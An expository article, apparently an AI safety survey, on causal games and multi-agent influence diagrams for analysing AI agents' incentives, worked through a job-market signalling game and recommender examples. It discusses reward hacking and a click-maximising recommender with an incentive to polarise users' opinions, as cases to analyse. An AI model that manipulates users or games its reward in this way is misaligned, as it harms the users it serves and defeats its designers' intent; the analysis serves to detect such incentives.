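# Causal games and other compact game models for analysing AI agents' incentives

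## Games, diagrams and the question about an AI agent's incentives

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies situations in which several decision-makers act and each one's result depends on what the others do. The decision-makers are called agents, and the situation is called a game. A description of a game lists the agents, the actions open to each, and the payoff, a number, that each agent receives for each possible outcome. Agents may be people, firms or states. Researchers in AI safety also treat trained AI systems as agents, because a system trained to maximise a score behaves, to the extent that the training succeeds, like an agent with that score as its payoff.

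A game with many agents or variables soon becomes too large to write out in full, and since about 2000 computer scientists have invented several compact notations. One of these, the causal game, is a diagram of variables, decisions and payoffs, with arrows that show either causes or what an agent knows when it makes a decision. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, chiefly to analyse AI systems. The best-known alternatives are graphical games, whose diagrams show only which agents' actions affect each agent's payoff, and action-graph games, whose diagrams show only which actions affect it.

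### Two meanings of "incentive"

In game theory, an incentive is usually a gain from deviating. A strategy is an agent's plan for how to act, and a strategy profile lists every agent's strategy. An agent has an incentive to deviate if it could raise its expected payoff by switching strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no agent has such an incentive. Blum, Shelton and Koller (2006) use the word this way in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, and they also quantify the incentive. In an ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating.

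Work on AI safety mostly uses "incentive" to mean an agent's interest in a particular variable. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that learns to play the video game Pong. Its score gives it an incentive to send the ball where the opponent cannot reach it, and to learn where those places are. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses several exact versions of this idea. Below, "policy" means the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action, and "utility" means its payoff.

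- A variable has value of information if observing it before the decision would raise the best expected utility that the agent can attain.
- There is a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy makes the decision depend causally on it.
- There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the agent can change its utility by way of its effect on that variable.

Safety researchers care about control incentives because they distinguish a system that only predicts or serves from one that has a reason to tamper. The standard worry is a recommender system that maximises clicks, since it might get more clicks by shifting the user's opinions. *MONA* (2025) uses the concept to argue for a training method designed to counter reward hacking, which means collecting reward in ways the designers did not intend. Its theorem states that, at a given action, an agent under ordinary reinforcement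 learning has a control incentive on every state and reward from that step onward, while an agent under MONA has one only on the state and rewards of the current step.

The choice of model depends on which meaning of "incentive" is at issue. To find gains from deviating, an analyst needs only each agent's payoff under every strategy profile, so any notation that gives those payoffs will do. An analyst can state that an agent has an interest in a variable only if the model includes that variable, what the agent knows and what its decision affects.

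### Why payoff tables grow so fast

The simplest way to write down a game is a table with one entry for every combination of actions. With $n$ agents and $k$ actions each, the table has $k^n$ entries, each holding $n$ payoffs, one per agent. Adding one more agent multiplies the number of entries by $k$.

Blum and colleagues borrow an example from Vickrey and Koller. Landowners hold plots on both sides of a road, $L$ on each side, and each must build a factory, a residential neighbourhood or a shopping mall. The payoff table for one landowner has $3^{2L}$ entries. With ten plots on each side, that is about 3.5 billion entries, although each landowner's payoff depends only on its own building and those next door and across the road. Solving the game is no easier than storing it, because when every agent randomises over all its actions, one agent's expected payoff is a sum over every entry in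 its table.

Game theory's second standard notation is the game tree, or extensive form, which branches at each move in sequence and so can show who moves when. It too can grow exponentially with the number of agents. A more compact notation has to exploit some regularity in the game. One such regularity is that each agent's payoff depends on only a few neighbours. Another is that most variables depend directly on only a few others, and probability theory already had a notation for this.

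### Bayesian networks and d-separation

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend directly on it, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. The variables with arrows into $V$ are the parents of $V$. Each variable comes with a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and the probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of the relevant entries:

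$$P(v_1,\dots,v_m)=\prod_{j} P(v_j \mid \text{parents of } v_j).$$

Everitt and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set it off, and the alarm influences whether the security company calls. The diagram therefore has arrows from *burglar* and *earthquake* to *alarm*, and one from *alarm* to *call*. If each variable is either true or false, a full table of joint probabilities needs 15 independent numbers, while the network needs 8 (one each for burglar and earthquake, four for the alarm, and two for the call).

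The missing arrows carry information as well, and d-separation is the rule for extracting it. The rule answers this question: if someone already knows the values of a set of variables $Z$, can learning $Y$ still tell them anything about $X$? Trace every path between $X$ and $Y$, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The set $Z$ blocks a path in either of two cases:

- the path runs through a middle variable in a chain ($A \to W \to B$) or a fork ($A \leftarrow W \to B$), and $W$ is in $Z$;
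- the path runs into a collider ($A \to W \leftarrow B$), and neither $W$ nor anything downstream of $W$ is in $Z$.

If $Z$ blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$, it d-separates them. In the alarm network, *alarm* d-separates *burglar* from *call*, because once the owner knows that the alarm rang, the phone call gives no further information about burglars. *Burglar* and *earthquake* are independent when nothing is known, because the only path between them contains a collider, *alarm*. They become dependent once the owner hears the alarm. News of an earthquake then makes a burglary less likely, since the earthquake explains the noise. A call from the security company also makes them dependent, because the call is downstream of the alarm.

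If $Z$ d-separates two variables, they are independent given $Z$ whatever numbers go into the tables. Otherwise, they are dependent given $Z$ for at least one choice of numbers, but perhaps not for the actual one. A test for incentives based on d-separation can therefore rule out an incentive, but a positive result means only that some choice of probabilities and payoffs on that diagram would produce the incentive.

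### From one decision-maker to several

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added decision nodes, which represent choices, and utility nodes, which represent payoffs. The ordinary uncertain quantities are called chance variables. An arrow into a decision is called an information edge, and it means the agent knows the value at the arrow's tail when it decides. Everitt and colleagues draw a diagram of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to a user. *Physical activity* and *calorie intake* both affect *fitness*, which is the utility. The system cannot observe physical activity, but it can observe the step count from a fitness tracker, so the only arrow into the decision comes from *step count*. A decision node has no probability table until the agent picks a policy, which supplies one.

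Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended influence diagrams to several agents. They objected that tables and trees "obscure much of the structure of real-world games", and made variables the basic elements instead. Their earlier conference paper of the same title gave a more practical motive, which was that the difficulty of computing equilibria in large games had limited the use of game theory. In a multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, every decision and utility node belongs to a particular agent. An event that a single-agent diagram treats as chance may become another agent's choice. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) turns a military deterrence problem into a MAID in this way, by making the adversary's choice to attack or refrain the decision node of a second agent with its own utility.

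The formal apparatus is small. A decision rule $\pi_D$ gives the probability of each action at decision $D$ for every combination of values of its parents. An agent's policy $\pi^i$ is the set of its decision rules, and a policy profile $\pi$ collects the policies of all the agents. With a profile in place every node has its probabilities, the MAID becomes an ordinary Bayesian network, and the joint distribution is

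$$P^{\pi}(\mathbf{v})=\prod_{V \text{ not a decision}} P(v\mid \mathrm{pa}_V)\;\prod_{D \text{ a decision}} \pi_D(d\mid \mathrm{pa}_D),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_V$ stands for the values of the parents of $V$. Agent $i$'s expected utility is the expected sum of its utility nodes under this distribution. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$, no other policy would give $i$ a higher expected utility against the others' policies $\pi^{-i}$.

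Accounts differ on how much causal meaning a MAID already has. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Koller and Milch with the first synthesis of game theory and the causal modelling of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Hammond and colleagues give a more reserved and safer reading. They grant that decisions in a MAID act as interventions on the world, but hold that the arrows among the remaining variables need only describe statistical dependence. A causal game is a MAID that must also represent cause and effect correctly.

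### The job-market game

Hammond and colleagues use one small example to show how a causal game answers questions about cause and effect. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with probability ½ each, and knows which. The worker chooses whether to go to university and then applies to a firm, whose automated hiring system offers the job or rejects the application. The system sees whether the worker went to university but not the worker's temperament. Economists call this a signalling game, because an informed party acts and an uninformed one has to draw conclusions from the act.

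A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers the worker's payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for turning away a hard worker and 0 for turning away a lazy one.

| Temperament | University | Hiring system | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard-working | yes | job | 4 | 3 |
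| hard-working | yes | reject | −1 | −1 |
| hard-working | no | job | 5 | 3 |
| hard-working | no | reject | 0 | −1 |
| lazy | yes | job | 3 | −2 |
| lazy | yes | reject | −2 | 0 |
| lazy | no | job | 5 | −2 |
| lazy | no | reject | 0 | 0 |

The MAID has five nodes. *Temperament* is the only chance variable. *University* is the worker's decision, and *hiring* is the system's. The worker and the firm each have one utility node. Information edges run from *temperament* to *university* and from *university* to *hiring*. The worker's utility has arrows from *temperament*, *university* and *hiring*, and the firm's utility has arrows from *temperament* and *hiring* only.

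The diagram has no arrow from *temperament* to *hiring*, because the system does not know the applicant's temperament. It also has no arrow from *university* to the firm's utility, because the firm does not care about degrees in themselves. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) point out in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that a reader of the game tree has to infer the second fact by comparing payoffs at the leaves, and that the single hiring decision takes up four separate nodes in the tree. The diagram also supports inferences like those in the burglar-alarm example. *University* d-separates *temperament* from *hiring*, so anyone who knows that an applicant has a degree learns nothing more about the applicant's temperament by finding out that the system made an offer.

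The payoffs imply a simple rule for the firm. If $p$ is the probability that an applicant is hard-working, given the applicant's education, an offer yields $3p-2(1-p)$ and a rejection yields $-p$, so an offer is better whenever $p$ exceeds ⅓. Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of Nash equilibrium:

- The worker never goes to university, and the system hires applicants without a degree. What it would do with a graduate does not matter, as none appears. The worker's expected utility is 5.
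- Lazy workers stay away, and hard-working ones go with probability ½. The system hires every graduate and hires the others with probability ⅘. The worker expects 4.
- Everybody goes. The system hires graduates and would hire anyone else with probability at most ⅗. The worker expects 3½, having paid for a degree that reveals nothing.

The firm's expected payoff is ½ in all of these equilibria. In the equilibrium without university, the firm has no incentive to deviate, because rejecting everyone would bring −½. But if the system could see temperament and the worker kept to the same policy, the firm would hire only hard-working workers and expect 1½. A table of expected payoffs is enough to check whether deviating would help. It needs sixteen cells, because the worker and the system each have four deterministic policies. Because the payoffs are averaged over temperament, though, the table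 can't be used to work out what knowing temperament would be worth.

### The dispute

Advocates of causal games claim three advantages for them when the question is what an AI agent would gain from knowing, responding to or controlling something. Causal arrows determine what happens when someone outside the game changes a variable or a policy. Information edges show what each agent knows at each decision. Graphical tests let an analyst judge from the diagram whether an incentive can arise, before anyone has specified probabilities or payoffs, although the tests of Everitt and colleagues cover only a single agent with a single decision. Graphical games and action-graph games have the advantage of compactness, because they exploit payoff locality, meaning that each agent's payoff depends on only a few other agents or a few actions. In a game like that of the landowners, this saving can determine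 whether anyone can store the game, let alone solve it. As Blum and colleagues note, any graphical game is also a trivial MAID, with one decision and one utility node per agent. Such a MAID has no chance variables or information edges, however, and the main question is whether a claim about an AI agent's incentives can do without them.

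## Why some incentive questions need causal arrows

The argument for causal games starts from the premise that incentive claims are about what would happen if someone changed something from outside, or what would have happened if things had been different. The claim that a recommender system has an incentive to control a user's opinion is about what would happen to its clicks if that opinion were different and other things stayed the same. The claim that a system responds to a shutdown command means that a different command would lead to a different action. A probability distribution records how often values occur together, so even a complete set of distributions, one for every policy the agent could adopt, may not be enough to tell whether such a claim is true.

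### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels, each requiring a model with stronger assumptions than the level below. Hammond and colleagues extend his scheme to games. The job-market game shows how much the answers can differ between levels. In one equilibrium, half of the hard-working workers and none of the lazy ones go to university, and the hiring system hires every graduate. Suppose the hiring system keeps to this policy throughout.

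- **Association.** What payoff should an observer expect for a worker who went to university? Only hard-working people go, and all of them get the job, so the answer is 4.
- **Intervention.** What payoff would a worker expect if someone sent them to university regardless of temperament? Half of all workers are lazy, so the answer is ½ · 4 + ½ · 3 = 3½.
- **Counterfactual.** A particular worker stayed away. What would that worker have received by going? A third of those who stay away are hard-working, so the answer is ⅓ · 4 + ⅔ · 3 = 3⅓.

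Pearl writes an intervention that sets a variable $Y$ to the value $y$ as $do(Y=y)$. In the diagram, this *do-operator* removes every arrow into $Y$ and fixes $Y$ at $y$. All the other probability tables stay as they were:

$$P(\mathbf{v}\mid do(Y=y))=\prod_{V\neq Y}P(v\mid \mathrm{pa}_V)\qquad\text{for every } \mathbf{v} \text{ in which } Y=y.$$

Sending a worker to university removes the arrow from *temperament* to *university*, so the odds of laziness remain even. Seeing a worker at university leaves the arrow in place, so the observer learns something about temperament. A causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network in which removing the arrows into any variables someone sets, whether one or several, gives the right probabilities for the rest.

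Correct probability tables are not enough to answer counterfactual questions. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter 2013, first published in 1994) describes a bet on a fair coin. The gambler wins with probability ½ whether they bet heads or tails, so intervening on the bet doesn't change the probability of winning. But a gambler who bet heads and won would have lost by betting tails. A rigged game that pays out at random half the time, whatever the bet, has the same tables, but its winners would have won with either bet.

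A structural causal model removes this ambiguity. It moves all chance into exogenous variables, which stand for background factors that the model does not explain. In the version that Hammond and colleagues use, each ordinary variable has its own exogenous variable, and the exogenous variables are independent of one another. Each ordinary variable is a fixed function of its parents and its exogenous variable. An analyst answers a counterfactual question in three steps: update the probabilities of the exogenous variables given what happened, make the intervention, and compute the result. For the honest bet, the win on heads means that the coin fell heads, so changing the bet to tails gives a loss.

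The statistician A. P. Dawid objected that this extra detail requires modellers to specify deterministic relationships they may know nothing about, and that an arbitrary choice among them can change the answer to a counterfactual question (recounted in Everitt et al., 2019).

A MAID is a causal game if, for every policy profile, filling in the agents' decision rules produces a causal Bayesian network. It is a structural causal game if, for every profile of deterministic decision rules, filling them in produces a structural causal model. These conditions must hold even for profiles that no sensible agent would choose, not only for equilibria. An ordinary MAID only has to yield a Bayesian network with the right joint distribution, so its arrows need not represent causation.

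### The user's opinion as a means or a side effect

Suppose a recommender shows a user either neutral posts ($D=0$) or polarising posts ($D=1$). The user's opinion then becomes moderate ($X=0$) or polarised ($X=1$) to match, so $X=D$. The system's utility $U$ is the number of clicks, which is 5 after neutral posts and 8 after polarising ones. Two causal accounts fit these facts.

In the *means* model, polarised users click more, so the diagram is $D\to X\to U$, with $U=5+3X$. In the *side-effect* model, users click more on polarising posts whatever their opinions, and the posts also shift those opinions. The diagram is $X\leftarrow D\to U$, with $U=5+3D$. Let $q$ be the probability that the recommender's policy assigns to polarising posts.

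| | Means model | Side-effect model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of polarising posts, polarised opinion, 8 clicks | $q$ | $q$ |
| Probability of neutral posts, moderate opinion, 5 clicks | $1-q$ | $1-q$ |
| Probability of any other combination | 0 | 0 |
| Clicks from polarising posts under $do(X=0)$ | 5 | 8 |
| Clicks from neutral posts under $do(X=1)$ | 8 | 5 |

The formulas $5+3X$ and $5+3D$ agree whenever $X=D$, which holds under every policy. Each policy therefore produces the same joint distribution in both models, and the best policy in both is always to polarise. The models differ only for combinations that no policy produces, such as polarising posts with a moderate opinion. Producing these requires an intervention on the opinion.

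These combinations determine whether the recommender gains clicks through its effect on the opinion. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, suggest imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, here the opinion, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy switches to "neutral" while the second stays at "polarising", clicks fall from 8 to 5 in the means model but stay at 8 in the side-effect model. So the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the opinion only in the means model.

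The two recommenders behave identically, but the difference between the models matters to anyone who plans to change the set-up. Suppose the designers find a way to keep opinions steady whatever people read. In the means model, polarising posts then get no extra clicks, so the system has no reason to prefer them. In the side-effect model, they still get three more clicks. Designers who had only the joint distributions could not tell whether this change would remove the incentive to recommend polarising posts.

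An appendix to *Agent Incentives* gives the general form of this pair. Everitt and colleagues compare a diagram that includes the true arrow from $X$ to $U$ with one that omits it, and conclude that only the first gets the incentives right. They also say that $X$ has positive value of control, meaning that the agent could do better by setting $X$ directly. In the example above, $X$ has no such value, because the recommender already gets the maximum of 8 clicks. It would have positive value of control in the means model if an extreme opinion that no available post could produce brought 10 clicks.

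The example relies on an opinion that copies the post exactly. If one user in ten kept a moderate opinion after polarising posts, those users would click 5 times in the means model and 8 times in the side-effect model, so records of posts, opinions and clicks would distinguish the two models. The two models prove that the distributions can fail to settle a question about control, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

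### When more data does not help

For response incentives, the appendix uses a different pair of diagrams, and the result holds with or without noise. An arrow runs from variable $Y$ to variable $X$ in the true diagram and from $X$ to $Y$ in the rival diagram. The two diagrams again have the same joint distribution under every policy, but $Y$ can have a response incentive only in the true one.

For example, let $Y$ be a user's interest in football and $X$ a subscription to a football channel. Half of all users have the interest, half have the subscription, and the two agree for nine users in ten. The recommender sees only the subscription. It shows either a football post, which gets a click if the user is interested in football, or a cooking post, which gets a click if the user is not. The interest may lead people to subscribe, or the subscription may have come free with a phone contract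 and created the interest. Bayes' rule lets an analyst write the same joint distribution with the arrow in either direction, so passive records can't show which explanation is true, however many there are. In both cases, the best policy is to show football posts to subscribers and cooking posts to everyone else, which earns a click 90% of the time.

Suppose someone makes a user interested in football, which is the intervention $do(Y=1)$. If interest leads to subscription, the recommender shows that user a football post with probability 0.9. If subscription creates interest, the intervention does not change the subscription, and the probability stays at 0.5. The recommender's policy is the same in both cases, but its decision depends causally on interest only in the first.

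The pair also shows that some incentive questions don't need causal arrows. If the recommender could see the user's interest directly, it would get a click every time instead of 90% of the time, whichever way the arrow points. This gain of 0.1 is the interest's value of information, and Everitt and colleagues note that their results on value of information do not require a causal diagram. However, the model must still predict correctly how each decision affects the utility, and the test covers only variables that the decision cannot affect. The analysis therefore still relies on some causal knowledge, namely knowledge of the consequences of the agent's own choices.

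### Heckerman and Shachter's weaker requirement

Heckerman and Shachter built a notion of causality around that kind of knowledge. They came from decision analysis, where influence diagrams originated, and preferred to ask what people use causality for rather than what it is. Their basic concept is the *fixed set*, the set of variables that would take the same values whatever the decision-maker chose. They call an influence diagram causal if decisions can affect each variable only through its parents. The modeller has to get cause and effect right downstream of the decisions, but elsewhere the arrows may represent only dependence.

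On this view, causal claims depend on which decisions are available. In one example, a person decides whether to smoke and what to eat. Neither choice alters the person's genotype, so looking for its causes has no practical use. If gene therapy became an option, genotype would no longer be fixed, and the therapy would count as one of its causes.

Both recommender diagrams meet this weaker requirement. Because $X=D$, the number of clicks stays the same once either the opinion or the post has a given value. Under Heckerman and Shachter's definition of cause, clicks and the opinion also cause each other, which they noted can happen when one variable determines the other. The football diagrams meet the weaker requirement too, since the recommender's choice affects neither interest nor subscription. Everitt and colleagues conclude that control and response incentives need the stronger requirement,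 under which every arrow reflects a causal relationship, and their two pairs of diagrams support that conclusion.

The two notions are closer than they may appear. If we add a decision that lets the designers hold opinions steady, Heckerman and Shachter's requirement tells the recommender diagrams apart. In the side-effect world, a moderate opinion can now accompany either 5 clicks or 8, so the opinion no longer accounts for the clicks, and the diagram $D\to X\to U$ fails the requirement. Everitt and colleagues note in a remark on related work that attaching a new decision to every variable makes such a diagram fully causal. The stronger notion therefore amounts to the weaker one plus an imagined outside decision at each variable, and anyone who doubts that these imagined decisions make sense has reason to doubt the incentives that depend on them.

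### Is a causal model strictly necessary?

The Alignment Forum post makes a stronger claim than the appendix. Its introduction says a causal model of the agent's environment is "strictly necessary for a full incentive analysis", because some incentives can only be inferred from such a model. This argument is sound for a *full* analysis, since one incentive that requires causal knowledge is enough to make the model necessary. The post's conclusion extends the claim to most types of incentive. However, Everitt and colleagues also suggest that future research extend a result by Miller and colleagues to establish which incentives strictly require a causal model.

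Of the four concepts in *Agent Incentives*, value of control, response incentives and instrumental control incentives depend on the causal reading, and value of information does not. But those three are defined by interventions or counterfactuals, so an analyst naturally needs to know the results of interventions to apply them. The choice of definitions therefore needs a defence. The best one is the example of the two recommenders, because a definition that used only the joint distribution would have to treat them alike, although a remedy that removes the motive in one leaves it intact in the other.

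Even for control and response, an analyst needs only to know the effects of interventions, and a diagram is one way to record them. The means and side-effect models differ in how many clicks follow when the post is polarising and the opinion moderate. An analyst could list the number of clicks for all four combinations of post and opinion, including the two that never occur, as long as everyone understood the numbers as the results of setting both variables. A game tree with extra moves for outside changes could hold the same facts. The premise rules out models that lack this information, however compact they are. The choice between formats that contain it has to depend on other things, such as size and ease of use.

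### Who supplies the arrows?

One objection is that the analyst must already know which variables matter and which way the arrows run, and these are the hardest things to find out. If the analyst has to know that opinions drive clicks before concluding that the recommender gains by changing opinions, the diagram seems to add little.

Everitt and colleagues accept in *Agent Incentives* that the causal relationships must be known, but reply that all causal models require this and that the designers' own choices about an agent and its objective often determine the relationships. Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that modelling a problem as a causal game takes essentially the same assumptions as an ordinary causal model, with further assumptions about how agents make decisions if the analyst also wants to model how their policies adjust. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues adds that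 the rough structure of a situation is often easier to know or guess than the exact probabilities, and that where the structure is in doubt, the analysis is simple enough to repeat for several candidate diagrams. An analyst who tried both recommender diagrams would find a control incentive in only one, and would then know which fact about users to investigate.

The analyst may not need to settle every arrow. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (Heckerman, 2013) argues for reasoning about cause locally, because a decision may not depend on whether a particular dependency is causal. For example, an analyst who only wants to know how posts affect clicks doesn't need to know whether being a football fan leads people to subscribe or the other way round.

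These replies show that causal games are no worse off than other causal models, but the causal assumptions that all these models need may still be hard to justify. For AI systems, they are hardest to justify where the stakes are greatest. Designers know what their system observes and how they compute its reward because they built those parts, but they can't learn from the design whether a change of opinion makes people click more, because that depends on human psychology.

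The choice of variables can also cause errors. In Heckerman and Shachter's lifestyle example, the decision to smoke affects lung cancer, the decision about diet affects cardiovascular health, and genotype links the two health outcomes. If the modeller leaves out genotype, the diagram needs extra arrows to record the remaining correlation between the two outcomes. These arrows create a route from smoking to cardiovascular health, although smoking has no effect on it in the example. An analyst who looked for incentives by tracing routes could then report one that does not exist. Leaving out the user's opinion would cause the opposite error, because an analyst cannot find an incentive on a missing variable.

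It can also be unclear what counts as an intervention. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, by Heckerman and Shachter, gives the example of testing whether wealth makes people happy by giving someone a large sum and telling them it was stolen. This intervenes on wealth alone only if the person does not care where the money came from. Otherwise the gift also affects happiness directly. Deciding whether an action changes just one variable therefore requires some knowledge of what causes the others. The same problem arises in trying to hold users' opinions steady by showing them counter-arguments, because the counter-arguments might change how much people click for reasons unrelated to their opinions. The expression $do(X=0)$ is precisely defined in the model, but it may not correspond to anything that anyone can do to a real user.

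Finally, a correct diagram describes the agent's actual situation, which may differ from what the agent believes. The 2019 paper lists this as a limitation because incentives often depend as much on an agent's beliefs as on reality. If a recommender is trained only on records in which opinions always match posts, nothing in its training data distinguishes the means model from the side-effect model. Its designers may show by experiment that opinions drive clicks, and correctly conclude that the recommender benefits by influencing them, but this doesn't show that the trained system represents opinions at all.

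## Changing a policy that other agents may or may not know about

Setting a variable with the do-operator leaves every other probability table unchanged. In a game, some of those tables are policies, and agents may revise their policies when they learn of a change. The second premise in the argument for causal games is therefore that the effect of an intervention depends on whether the other agents can adapt to it. For example, when something disrupts one agent's production in a supply chain, the effect on the whole chain depends on whether the other agents know about the disruption and how they adjust (Fox, 2024, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*).

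Hammond and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of intervention. A *post-policy* intervention happens without the agents' knowledge, after they have chosen their policies, so everyone else carries on as before. A *pre-policy* intervention is one the agents know about when they choose their policies, so they choose them for a slightly different game. To work out the effect of a post-policy intervention, an analyst solves the game and then changes it, while for a pre-policy intervention the order is reversed. The distinction depends on what the agents know rather than when the change is made, so a change made long before anyone acts is still post-policy if no agent knows about it. In the job-market game, where the hiring system is automated, a change is pre-policy if the firm learns about it in time to reset the system.

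### Adding the policies to the diagram

The ordinary diagram of the job-market game has no arrow showing that the firm's best hiring policy depends on which workers go to university. Hammond and colleagues add such arrows in what they call a mechanised graph, which an analyst can build in three steps.

1. Draw the ordinary diagram, with *temperament*, *university*, *hiring* and the two utility nodes.
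2. Give each of these five variables an extra parent, called its mechanism variable, which stands for the table that governs it. For a decision, this is the agent's decision rule. For the other variables, it is the probabilities or payoffs. The five new nodes are the *university rule*, the *hiring rule*, the *temperament odds*, the *worker's payoffs* and the *firm's payoffs*.
3. Draw an arrow into each decision rule from every other mechanism variable that affects the agent's choice of rule.

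After the second step, the mechanisms are still independent of one another, as causal models usually assume. The third step removes that assumption and can create loops, since the worker's best rule depends on the firm's rule and vice versa.

The third step requires an assumption about how agents choose. Hammond and colleagues state it as a *rationality relation* for each decision, which specifies the rules the agent might pick for each setting of the mechanism variables that feed into its choice. It has to allow several rules, because an agent may be indifferent between them. The usual relation is best response. For a decision $D$ of agent $i$, with $\pi_{-D}$ standing for all the other decision rules, it is

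$$\pi_D \in r_D \iff \pi_D \in \arg\max_{\hat\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\hat\pi_D,\,\pi_{-D})}\big[\text{sum of } i\text{'s utilities}\big].$$

A policy profile that satisfies every agent's relation is a *rational outcome*. If each agent has one decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria. An analyst who doubts that the agents optimise perfectly can use another relation, such as one that accepts any rule within ε of the best.

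### Which arrows to draw

Koller and Milch had already worked out when one decision rule matters to another. A rule is *strategically relevant* to a second rule if, for some choice of probabilities and payoffs, changing only the first can turn a best choice of the second into one that is no longer best. Their graphical test for this is called *s-reachability*. To check whether the rule at decision $D'$ is relevant to agent $i$'s rule at decision $D$, attach the node $\Pi_{D'}$ for the former to $D'$, treat $D$ and everything the agent observes at $D$ as known, and look for an open path from $\Pi_{D'}$ to any of agent $i$'s utilities downstream of $D$. The rule is relevant exactly when d-separation fails:

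$$\Pi_{D'} \not\perp \big(U^i \cap \mathrm{Desc}_D\big) \mid D, \mathrm{Pa}_D .$$

At the firm's hiring decision, the known variables are *hiring* and *university*. The path to check is *university rule* → *university* ← *temperament* → *firm's utility*. It is open at *university* because that is a collider whose value is known, and at *temperament* because its value is unknown. The university rule is therefore relevant to the hiring rule. This makes sense, since what a degree reveals about an applicant depends on who chooses to get one. Fox finds the same path in a version of the game where the worker's signal costs nothing, and remarks that this dependence may be less obvious than the worker's reliance on the firm. For the worker, the known variables are *temperament* and *university*, and the path *hiring rule* → *hiring* → *worker's utility* is open, so the hiring rule is relevant to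 the university rule.

The test also works for payoffs and probabilities. The worker's payoffs are not relevant to the hiring rule, because every path from them is blocked at the worker's utility, a collider that the system does not observe. A firm that already knows how workers behave does not need to know what a degree costs them. Tuition costs can still affect hiring, but only through the university rule.

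Hammond and colleagues also describe a variant in which the firm cares only whether the applicant has a degree. The arrow into the firm's utility comes from *university* instead of *temperament*, which closes the path from the university rule to that utility. The firm can choose its best response to each level of education without knowing which workers study.

Under the exact test for plain best responses, a mechanism is also relevant if it affects how likely the agent is to make each possible observation. This is because a best response can include any action for an observation that never occurs. The temperament odds are relevant to the university rule only for this reason. If there were no lazy workers, any plan for lazy workers could be part of a best response.

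With this clause, the mechanised graph has arrows into the university rule from the temperament odds, the worker's payoffs and the hiring rule. The arrows into the hiring rule come from the temperament odds, the firm's payoffs and the university rule.

### Solving the job-market game

Let $x$ be the probability that the hiring system offers a graduate the job, and $y$ the same probability for a non-graduate. A hard-working worker expects a payoff of $5x-1$ from going to university and $5y$ from staying away, and so prefers to go if $x-y>\tfrac15$. A lazy worker prefers to go if $x-y>\tfrac25$. The firm prefers to hire an applicant who is hard-working with probability above $\tfrac13$, and is indifferent at $\tfrac13$. These conditions yield only the three kinds of equilibrium already described.

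- If $x-y<\tfrac15$, nobody goes. Non-graduates are then hard-working with probability ½, so the system hires them all and $y=1$. No graduate ever appears, so $x$ can be any probability $q$ from 0 to 1. The worker expects 5. This is the *no-university* equilibrium.
- If $x-y=\tfrac15$, lazy workers stay away and hard-working ones are indifferent. Some of them must go, since otherwise $y$ would be 1 and $x$ would have to exceed 1. All graduates are hard-working, so $x=1$ and $y=\tfrac45$. The firm will randomise over non-graduates only if exactly a third of them are hard-working, which happens when half of the hard-working workers go. Both types expect 4. This is the *half-and-half* equilibrium.
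- If $x-y$ lies between ⅕ and ⅖, all the hard-working workers go and no lazy ones do. The system would then hire every graduate and nobody else, which would make the gap 1, so there is no equilibrium here.
- If $x-y\ge\tfrac25$, all the hard-working workers go. If any lazy workers stayed away, non-graduates would all be lazy and $y$ would be 0, while graduates would be hard-working with probability at least ½, so $x$ would be 1. The gap would again be 1, and the lazy workers would rather go too. So everybody goes, the system hires every graduate, and $y$ can be any probability $r$ up to ⅗. The worker expects 7/2. This is the *everyone-goes* equilibrium.

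### Sending workers to university, secretly and openly

Suppose someone sends every worker to university and the firm does not find out. This is a post-policy intervention on the ordinary variable *university*, so the hiring system keeps its existing policy. The worker gets the job with probability $x$ and loses 1 or 2 units of utility by attending, with equal probability, for an expected utility of $5x-\tfrac32$. In the half-and-half and everyone-goes equilibria, $x=1$ and the worker's expected utility is 7/2. In the no-university equilibrium, $x=q$, so the worker's expected utility is $5q-\tfrac32$.

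The complete answer to this question is every number from −3/2 to 7/2. Hammond and colleagues list only −3/2 and 7/2, the values for $q=0$ and $q=1$, but their definition of an answer includes one value for every equilibrium, and they allow $q$ to be any probability. While nobody went to university, the choice of $q$ did not affect the firm's payoff. Once workers arrive with degrees, $q$ determines how likely they are to get the job.

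Hammond and colleagues' example of a pre-policy intervention is a lottery that gives university places to half of all workers regardless of temperament. The firm hears about it before it sets its hiring policy. In the mechanised graph, this intervention removes the arrows into the university rule and fixes that rule, and the hiring rule must be a best response to it. Degrees are now independent of temperament, so every applicant is hard-working with probability ½ and the firm always hires. The worker gets 5 minus an average cost of ¾, which is 17/4.

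These two cases differ in whether they are lotteries and whether they are announced. The table separates these differences by giving the worker's expected utility for each combination.

| Hiring policy | No intervention | Everyone sent to university | Lottery for half the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept from no-university equilibrium | 5 | $5q-\tfrac32$ | $\tfrac74+\tfrac52 q$ |
| kept from half-and-half equilibrium | 4 | 7/2 | 15/4 |
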